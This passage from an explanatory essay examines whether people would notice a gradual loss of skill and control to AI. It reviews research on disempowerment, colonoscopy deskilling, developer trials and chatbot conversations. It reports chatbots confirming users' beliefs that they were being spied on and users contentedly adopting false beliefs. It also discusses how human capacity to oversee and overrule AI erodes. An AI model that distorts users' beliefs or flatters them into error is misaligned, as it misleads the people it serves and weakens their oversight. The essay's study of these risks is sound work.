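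The skill could disappear before the people who remember it do. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in abilities they think AI will soon take over, even before it can. An office might then stop training people to assess claims unaided while half of its staff still knew how. New recruits might assume that claims assessment had always consisted of approving what the system proposed, just as the young fishers in Arraial do Cabo thought a kind of shark was naturally rare.

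### Nothing to count

Researchers could test fishers' memories because ports had weighed the catch, but agency has no agreed unit of measurement. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of the systems they want to measure have no external reference points.

Some partial measures exist. By Kulveit and colleagues' figures, about 60% of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century, so a fall to 30% would be hard to miss. But people could lose influence without losing income, if they kept their salaries while approving decisions they no longer understood, or lived comfortably on state payments they had no power to set. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the share of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of laws. All three would be useful, though laws were complicated long before AI. Kasirzadeh proposes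 a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do, but she leaves open where the danger thresholds would lie.

Asking people how much agency they have could give the wrong answer. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and home visits. Four of the nine researchers, including the lead author, are listed as working for Google. Participants commonly felt that AI had made them better at finishing tasks, thinking clearly, handling emotions or dealing with other people. They less often felt better able to deal with institutions, and few felt they had any power over what AI would do to society. The researchers warn that people who feel more capable may not have more power or keep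 their abilities in the long run. A survey that asked for a single score might therefore show agency rising while people lost their say over institutions.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests counting how often people challenge an AI system's recommendations. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Sahoo treats a falling rate as a sign that people are losing the ability to object and coming to see the system's authority as normal.

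But the rate would also fall if the system improved. Suppose the system is wrong in 10% of cases and staff catch half of the errors, so they challenge 5% of its recommendations. If the rate later drops to 1%, the system may now be wrong only 2% of the time, or it may be as bad as before, with staff catching a tenth of its errors instead of half. The answers about Murray cod in 1903 have the same problem, because they could reflect a change in the fish or in the fishers. An office could find out which had changed by planting known errors every year and recording how many its staff catch.

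Measurement of how well people work without AI would have to begin early, because nobody in 2040 will be able to test how well a claims officer of 2020 worked without it, whereas archaeologists can dig up oyster shells centuries later. Old case files and appeal records would help, though they show what people decided rather than what they were able to do.

### Easy to undo one at a time

Delegating a task to AI is not in itself a loss of agency. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that people may still be able to overrule the system, replace it, or change the rules for using it. On their account, people are permanently disempowered only when they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and have no realistic way to regain it.

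A series of reversible steps can still add up to an irreversible change. A benefits office with 20 caseworkers might, at each step, give two caseworkers' work to an AI system and lay those two off. If the system fails, the remaining caseworkers have to cover the work until the office can train new ones, and each step leaves fewer of them to do it.

| Steps taken | Caseworkers left | Extra work for each if the office reverses the last step | Extra work for each if it reverses every step |
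|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 11% | 11% |
| 4 | 12 | 17% | 67% |
| 8 | 4 | 50% | 400% |
| 9 | 2 | 100% | 900% |

The office could reverse the first step with a little overtime. After eight steps, people could still reverse the last one for a while by working very hard, but reversing all eight would require them to do five times their normal work, which nobody can do. The manager who approved the eighth step could truthfully say that it took away no more work than the first. If she checked only whether the office could undo that step, she would miss how much harder it had become to undo all eight.

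The office could hire caseworkers from elsewhere, as long as other offices still employed them. If every office had taken the same steps, there would be few to hire. As with the Ithaca railway, each office would have decided only about its own staff, without anyone deciding whether the profession should survive.

Competition makes a gradual loss of human agency harder to stop. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose business to firms that don't. Someone running a firm could remember every past reduction in oversight, object to how much had been lost overall, and still reduce it again to keep the firm solvent.

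In the early stages, people may also still hold every job. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, expect unaided people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. Such a team could win on speed or quality even if its work reflected human values less well, and the office would look much the same to an outsider as it did before.

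### Losing the ability to notice

As people lose agency to AI, they may lose the ability they need to recognise the loss, whereas a fisherman whose catch shrinks can still count fish. For example, a caseworker who no longer assesses claims will gradually get worse at telling when the AI system has assessed one badly. The forum post *I started with a workplace question* raises this possibility about human oversight in general, though only as an interpretation of survey answers.

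People can often discover that they have lost a skill by trying to use it. The caseworker could put the system aside for a day and see how she did. She would find it harder to notice that the system's decisions had got worse, because she would need the skill herself or help from someone who still had it. Kulveit and colleagues foresee governments whose AI systems are so complicated that officials need more AI to review them.

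The public could also lose some of the people who would notice problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), when organisations delegate lending, hiring or medical diagnosis to AI, people lose someone inside the institution who used judgement on their behalf. A loan officer who thought a rule was unfair might have told her manager, while a rejected applicant sees only his own case. But the survey also predicts that people will feel powerless when they can't understand or appeal decisions made about them. If that is right, they would not have come to see their situation as normal.

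People who couldn't recognise British birds by sight knew less about which ones had declined. Ecologists can still count the birds even if local people can't name them. But if specialists also came to rely on AI, there might be no similarly independent observer of a loss of human agency.

### Whether people would just let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios like these leave out how people respond. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat the public as onlookers. In his view, people interpret what new technology is doing to them, organise, and sometimes fight, which can slow, divert or stop it.

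Jedlička's historical examples of resistance to technology include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He thinks resistance to AI has already begun, with hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and a 2023 strike in which Hollywood writers demanded rules on its use. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than the Luddites were. He also draws on reactance theory, the idea that people try to get a freedom back when they feel someone is taking it away.

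People may even act before the loss occurs. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, where customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. With AI, the expectation could instead prevent the feared loss, if it led people to restrict the technology in time. He uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt change in society that happens because people expect a technological breakthrough, whether or not the breakthrough comes.

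One serious difference from the fish is that people have argued loudly about losing control to AI, whereas hardly anyone warned the people of Arraial do Cabo that a particular shark would vanish. Written warnings could work as a kind of fixed baseline, since people can compare the present with what someone feared in 2025 as well as with what they remember. But a frightening forecast might also make smaller losses seem minor. Someone who expected robots to take over, for example, may not be much troubled that no human will read her benefits appeal.

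The criticism is a little too sweeping. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and recommend laws, taxes and cultural norms to limit the influence of AI. They argue that a state with AI-run surveillance and security forces could anticipate unrest and suppress it. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, citizens resist surveillance, but governments respond with more of it, so the resistance only reinforces the loop. Jedlička is right, though, that neither paper seriously explores what would happen if the public won.

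His own examples don't show that it would. He concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect. The Luddites noticed what was happening to them, but factories spread anyway. A few generations later, most people probably thought of factory work as normal. Resistance can delay that kind of acceptance without preventing it.

Reactance also depends on people feeling that someone is taking a freedom from them. A person who asks a chatbot to write her emails has chosen to do so, and may never feel that she has lost anything. Even without amnesia, people may not resist. In the interviews by Beacock and colleagues, many people worried that they were becoming dependent on AI or losing mental sharpness, but still did not plan to use it less. One German participant felt powerless over how AI would affect society and said that it was "just going to happen."

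Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for an extended period before unrest broke out, seemingly from nowhere. People could therefore treat each stage as normal for years. His objection would hold if they could still reverse the change when the unrest came, but the unrest might come too late if the caseworkers had already gone.

### Reacting to the wrong things

Sahoo's paper suggests another reason public reaction might not help. "Policy myopia" is the tendency of governments to deal with visible crises and neglect slow problems. Sahoo argues that AI systems that select information to attract attention would make this worse. Each crisis would take money and skilled staff away from preventing the next one. Officials would then have less time and expertise to question AI recommendations, so they would delegate more. The public might often be angry about the latest scandal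 but not about a gradual loss of human agency that never caused a scandal.

Official complaints procedures might not help much. Sahoo suggests that people whose objections were logged and reviewed could feel they still had a say, even if almost none of the objections succeeded. NASA's waivers before the *Challenger* disaster had a similar effect, because everyone could see that the agency was following its own rules.

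Sahoo models the decline with a simple equation. "Capacity" here means the ability of human institutions to question and change what AI systems recommend:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

Sahoo estimates that if officials delegate half of their decisions and their unused capacity shrinks by 13% a year, halving in about five years, the point of no return is 15 to 20 years away. Slower rates give 40 to 50 years and faster ones 8 to 12. The rates come from loose analogies to cases such as prison privatisation and military contracting, so these estimates are only illustrative.

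A more basic weakness is that the model's equation includes nothing that could raise capacity. Capacity can only stay level or fall, so any delegation that continues will eventually exhaust it. This explains why capacity runs out at every rate tested, a result Sahoo finds significant. Adding a term for training, new laws or protest might change the result. The omission is Jedlička's complaint in mathematical form, and Sahoo concedes that a smooth model like this can't represent revolutions or other sudden changes.

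Sahoo's historical evidence is weak too. The paper reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, never recovering after the financial crisis, and that its share of the federal budget fell from about 86% to 52%. The dollar amounts and the percentages can't both be right, because the budget runs to trillions of dollars. Even correct figures would show only that crises crowd out prevention, which can happen without AI. Sahoo's argument is therefore a plausible but mostly untested answer to Jedlička.

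### Calculators

People have handed over many tasks without regretting it. Plenty of adults can no longer do long division on paper, and few of them feel less in control of their lives. They have lost a skill that clerks had in 1950, but a calculator probably gives most people more agency. They can check a loan agreement in a minute and confirm the answer on another calculator if they doubt it.

Much of what people now ask of AI may turn out to involve no real loss of agency. One man interviewed by Beacock and colleagues photographed a broken door, and a chatbot identified a part whose name he didn't know. He doesn't seem to have lost anything by asking. A researcher who counted every delegation as a loss of agency would find a decline almost everywhere, much as Americans have for 70 years reported a moral decline that probably didn't happen.

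Kulveit and colleagues answer that a calculator does arithmetic but leaves people to decide what to calculate and what the answer means, whereas AI systems can increasingly make those judgements too. When machines took over narrow tasks, people moved on to more complicated ones. If AI could do nearly all of those as well, people would have little left to move on to. This is a good reason not to rely on the calculator as a precedent, but the argument depends on how capable AI becomes and how much judgement people choose to hand over. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helping people and displacing them as an open research question.

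People can easily test a calculator's answers, buy another calculator, or go back to pencil and paper after a little practice. The calculator's maker also has no interest in what the sum comes to. These are things to check for in an AI system, and one that ranks job applicants may lack all of them. Rejected applicants can't check its reasoning or choose a different system, and the company that supplies it may profit from how it ranks them.

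### When people approve of the change

A new norm isn't wrong just because it is new. People might learn exactly how officials used to decide benefit claims, including the delays and prejudice, and prefer to leave the decisions to AI. Even Kulveit and colleagues say that a culture in which AI systems made most of the books and films and served as companions to many people would not be obviously bad in itself. They object that people would be less able to steer how that culture changed.

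Contentment may, however, be an adaptive preference, like that of Elster's fox, which decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. If AI systems supplied most of people's news, advice and company, they would also influence the tastes by which people judged their reliance on AI. People's approval would not be worthless, since all cultures shape what their members want. But it would be harder to find someone whose opinion the systems had not affected, or to compile a record of the past without their help.

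It matters, then, whether people can still change their minds. Suppose a town lets an AI system decide planning applications, and its residents like the results. If the town keeps a few planners who handle some applications themselves, residents can compare their decisions with the system's and take the work back. Without these planners, residents may be just as happy, but they have nothing to compare the system with and nobody to do the job if they come to dislike it. Keeping planners costs money every year for an ability the town may never need, so an official looking for savings would find them easy to cut.

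## What has been observed so far about AI, skill and control

To show that people have come to treat a loss of skill or control as normal, researchers have to measure the loss and find out whether the people affected have noticed it. Papworth and colleagues set much the same requirements in their work on birds. Research on AI has so far mostly either measured the loss or examined whether people notice it, but not both.

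### Polish colonoscopies

The best-known measurement of a loss of skill comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres started using an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. They used it only on some days, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

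Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The six-point drop has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

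Something other than AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people off their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the data rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382, including those done with AI, in the second. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal of the study, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) points out that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera. That time could significantly affect how much they found.

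The results from the days with AI raise the same doubt. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is lower than the 28.4% they had managed before they had any help. If the AI was useful, something else must have pulled their results down. A loss of skill could have done that, but so could busier clinics or different patients. (After adjustment, the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% was not statistically significant.)

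"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word. These doctors had an average of 28 years' experience and still did about half of their colonoscopies unaided, so it would be surprising if they forgot how to spot an adenoma within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less focused and less motivated when the AI was off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest in a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, that doctors with a reliable AI system move their attention to other parts of the job. That does no harm until the system is missing or wrong. In reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two of his co-authors said they had meant to generate a hypothesis, which better trials should test.

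A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

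| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after AI arrived (Poland) or was gone (Norway) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither Norwegian group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp at the end were 0.93 times what they had been at the start, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure of 0.69 is below that interval, so the trial is evidence against a lasting loss of that size, though that evidence comes from six people. It is harder to tell whether the less experienced doctors lost skill, because some did very few colonoscopies in the last phase and two years of practice could have hidden a loss.

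Pedersen and colleagues think the effect may be real but temporary. The Polish doctors switched between AI and no AI from day to day, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection over three years, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called reassuring, but the doctors they studied also had plenty of time to improve with practice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence of clinical deskilling, found only the Polish study, and treats it as an early signal.

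Nobody asked the Polish doctors whether they had noticed a change, and it would have been hard to notice. On average, each did 42 unaided colonoscopies in the first period and 34 in the second. At the old rate, a doctor would have found adenomas in about 10 of those 34 patients, and the actual average was about 8. A difference of two patients in three months could easily be due to chance, and doctors don't see the adenomas they miss. Diamond described the same problem, in which fluctuations hide a trend.

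If the drop is real, it may have shifted a baseline in medical research too. Trials of AI usually compare colonoscopies done with it against colonoscopies done without it in the same period. In the Polish centres, the detection rate was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, so AI appears to help, but both rates are below the 28.4% recorded before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that other trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way. Zhou replies that one would have to check whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI.

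### Conversations that people liked

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues studied control rather than skill. They searched 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025 for three kinds of risk: that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that ought to express their own values. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and a Claude model rated the conversations. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

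Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In some of the worst cases, the chatbot confirmed users' beliefs that people were spying on them. In others, users asked what to text a romantic interest, sent the chatbot's words unchanged and came back to ask what to send next.

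The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The rise is hard to interpret because the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. For example, if 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 300 are complaints about simple failures, a better model that eliminates 200 of those complaints would raise the risky share from 2% to 2.5%, even though the number of risky conversations stayed the same.

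Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to risky conversations, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief. But they rated conversations much lower than average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it. People apparently notice the harm when they regret sending a message. They are less likely to notice a false belief, because they would already have given it up if it seemed false to them.

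The ratings suggest that people can be content while a chatbot misleads them, but they don't show that anyone's standards have changed. The researchers looked at single conversations and did not follow users from one to the next, so they could not tell whether a man who asks a chatbot to write to his girlfriend used to write to her himself. They also count a lost skill as disempowerment only if people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values, so forgetting how to navigate by the stars would not count for someone with GPS.

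### Wrong about the present

The clearest evidence that people misjudge how AI affects their work comes from a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen experienced software developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

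That slowdown finding is probably out of date. In February 2026, METR reported on a second experiment, in which developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect, but METR thought it was probably underestimating the benefit because many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The original trial is still good evidence that skilled people can be wrong about whether something helps or hinders their own work.

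In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) studied a different mistake, which they call "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. They gave 1,372 people reasoning problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some problems and wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Having the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done helped, but the chatbot's errors still lowered their accuracy.

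Trusting a source that is usually right can be sensible, and people in an online experiment have little at stake. Still, the result suggests that people's confidence may be a poor guide to whether they are still in control.

| Research | What it measured about ability or control | What it measured about perception | Error it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Unaided detection before and after AI | Nothing | None |
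| *Who's in Charge?* | Risks in single conversations | Users' ratings | About the present |
| METR's 2025 trial | Time taken with and without AI | Developers' estimates of the time saved | About the present |
| Shaw and Nave | Accuracy with and without a chatbot | Confidence | About the present |

None of these studies shows people misjudging a change over time, which personal or generational amnesia would require. METR's trial comes closest. To estimate how much time AI had saved, developers had to imagine how long the task would have taken without it, and they may have misremembered how fast they used to be. But they may equally have misjudged how long they had just spent on the task, and METR didn't ask about their speed in earlier years.

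### People who say they have noticed

The daily chatbot users whom Beacock and colleagues interviewed had a lot to say about their agency, which is not what we would expect if they were quietly getting used to losing it. Most compared themselves with how they had been before AI and thought they had improved. One American business owner estimated that AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%. She had kept using a chatbot even after discovering, ten hours before a meeting with investors, that it had produced nothing for the presentation she had asked it to prepare.

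Some users also noticed signs that they were losing skill. In the paper, an American named Travis caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum, and told himself to do it in his head because he was "getting dumb". This bothered him, so he was clearly still judging himself by his old standard.

These interviews are evidence against the idea that people have forgotten what life was like before AI. They are much weaker evidence that people have gained agency, because nobody tested what the users could do. The developers in METR's study also felt that they had gained something. The interviewers also deliberately recruited enthusiastic early users, and people who had tried chatbots and given up might have answered differently.

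In 2021, 37% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That share had risen to 52% by 2023 and was 50% in June 2025. About six in ten people in the 2025 survey wanted more control over how AI was used in their own lives. Scientific American reports that 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in a survey of American health-care workers worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

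The surveys don't rule out some normalization. Concern hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, while many more people started using chatbots. People's worries may have been justified and stable, or people may have judged each year's AI against the previous year's. People may also want more control without thinking they used to have it. Even the youngest adults in the 2025 survey were about 15 when ChatGPT came out, so it is far too early for a survey of adults to reveal generational amnesia.

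In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their opinion deserves some weight because they see new systems before the public does and may risk their careers by speaking up. But the signers are self-selected, and someone can worry about the pace of AI development without feeling any loss of personal influence.

All this makes it hard to argue that the change is going unnoticed, but people may still come to accept it. Residents along a river can complain about pollution for years and eventually come to see it as normal.

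### Three-quarters of new code

Working practice has probably changed fastest in software. By Google's own figures, AI wrote more than 25% of the company's new code in October 2024, 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026. An engineer's idea of the job could therefore depend on when she was hired.

| Hired in | AI's share of new code on arrival | People's share on arrival | Fall in people's share by April 2026 |
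|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 25% | 75% | 67% |
| Autumn 2025 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| April 2026 | 75% | 25% | None yet |

The engineers hired in April 2026 are in the same position as fishers who start on a depleted stock, except that the earlier cohort joined only 18 months before them. They can ask colleagues what the work used to be like, and most of them presumably learned to program partly without AI. The table shows where a baseline could start, but there is no published evidence of what these engineers consider normal, and finding out would take interviews.

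The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of human agency. It can rise without people writing any less. If Google produced 100 units of code in 2024 and 300 in 2026, people would have written 75 units both times. The measure also gives a line of standard code the same weight as a line that decides who can read a customer's email. Google says its engineers still review and approve what the AI writes. If they understand the code, can reject it and could fix it themselves, they may have as much control as before, or more.

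If engineers approve code they don't understand because there is too much to read, they have lost some control, but the figure would still be 75%. A company could test for this by planting known errors for its engineers to catch, or by asking them to repair a program with the AI switched off.

### The study that nobody seems to have done

There appears to be no study that compares people who started before and after AI, asks both groups how things have changed, and checks their answers against independent data. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) probably comes closest. It compared the later performance of endoscopists trained with AI and endoscopists trained conventionally, and those trained with AI did better. But it included only six doctors, and it compared their skill rather than what they thought normal.

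Jacob Sherson, who directs a research centre on hybrid intelligence at Aarhus University, predicts in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight." Even then, people will need a record of earlier skills to compare against.

Colonoscopy would be a good place to start, since pathologists can confirm whether a growth was an adenoma. Researchers could introduce AI at randomly chosen dates in centres that don't yet use it. If something else changed in the meantime, as when Poland suspended its screening, the effect would show up in the centres still waiting for AI. The study would have to be large, with about 800 colonoscopies in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unaided detection from 28% to 22%, or about 3,400 for the same chance of detecting a fall to 25%.

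Patients change from year to year, so the doctors should also take a fixed test. They could watch recorded colonoscopies containing 100 confirmed adenomas and mark the ones they see. Watching a recording is easier than steering a camera, but the researchers could reuse the same recordings in 2040 if they kept them secret so that nobody could practise on them.

Each doctor would then say how many of the 100 a typical colleague would find unaided today, how many a typical colleague would have found in 2027, and how many a competent doctor should find. The researchers would repeat the test and the questions every few years, adding newly trained doctors each time.

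Suppose the typical score falls from 80 in 2027 to 60 in 2037. Veterans who say it was always 60 would have personal amnesia. If veterans remember 80 but newcomers assume it was always 60, that would be generational amnesia. A doctor who knows about the fall but now thinks 60 is good enough has neither kind of amnesia, and the researchers should ask why she thinks so. She may have a good reason, such as an AI system that finds 95 and rarely breaks down. If the scores don't fall at all, veterans who insist that young doctors can't do the job any more would have a memory illusion.

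Practice without AI may prevent the loss of skill that researchers want to measure. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular periods with AI off, and record doctors' performance with and without it separately. This sounds sensible for hospitals, but to measure how much skill doctors lose when they stop practising without AI, a study would need some centres to give doctors regular unaided practice and others to test them only briefly.

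The same approach could work for control as well as skill. A benefits office could record who can overrule its AI system, how often they do, and how often they turn out to be right. It could record how many staff could process claims without the system, and how long it would take to train more. It could also ask staff and claimants how much influence they have, how much they think people had in earlier years, and how much they should have.

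Most of this has to be recorded before AI arrives or soon after. Offices should keep the original answers as well as the averages, the exact wording of the questions, and the version of the AI system in use. They should also save a sample of cases that people decided without AI. Waiting could make such cases hard to collect. In its second experiment, a year after the first, METR had trouble getting developers to do some of their tasks without AI, even for pay.
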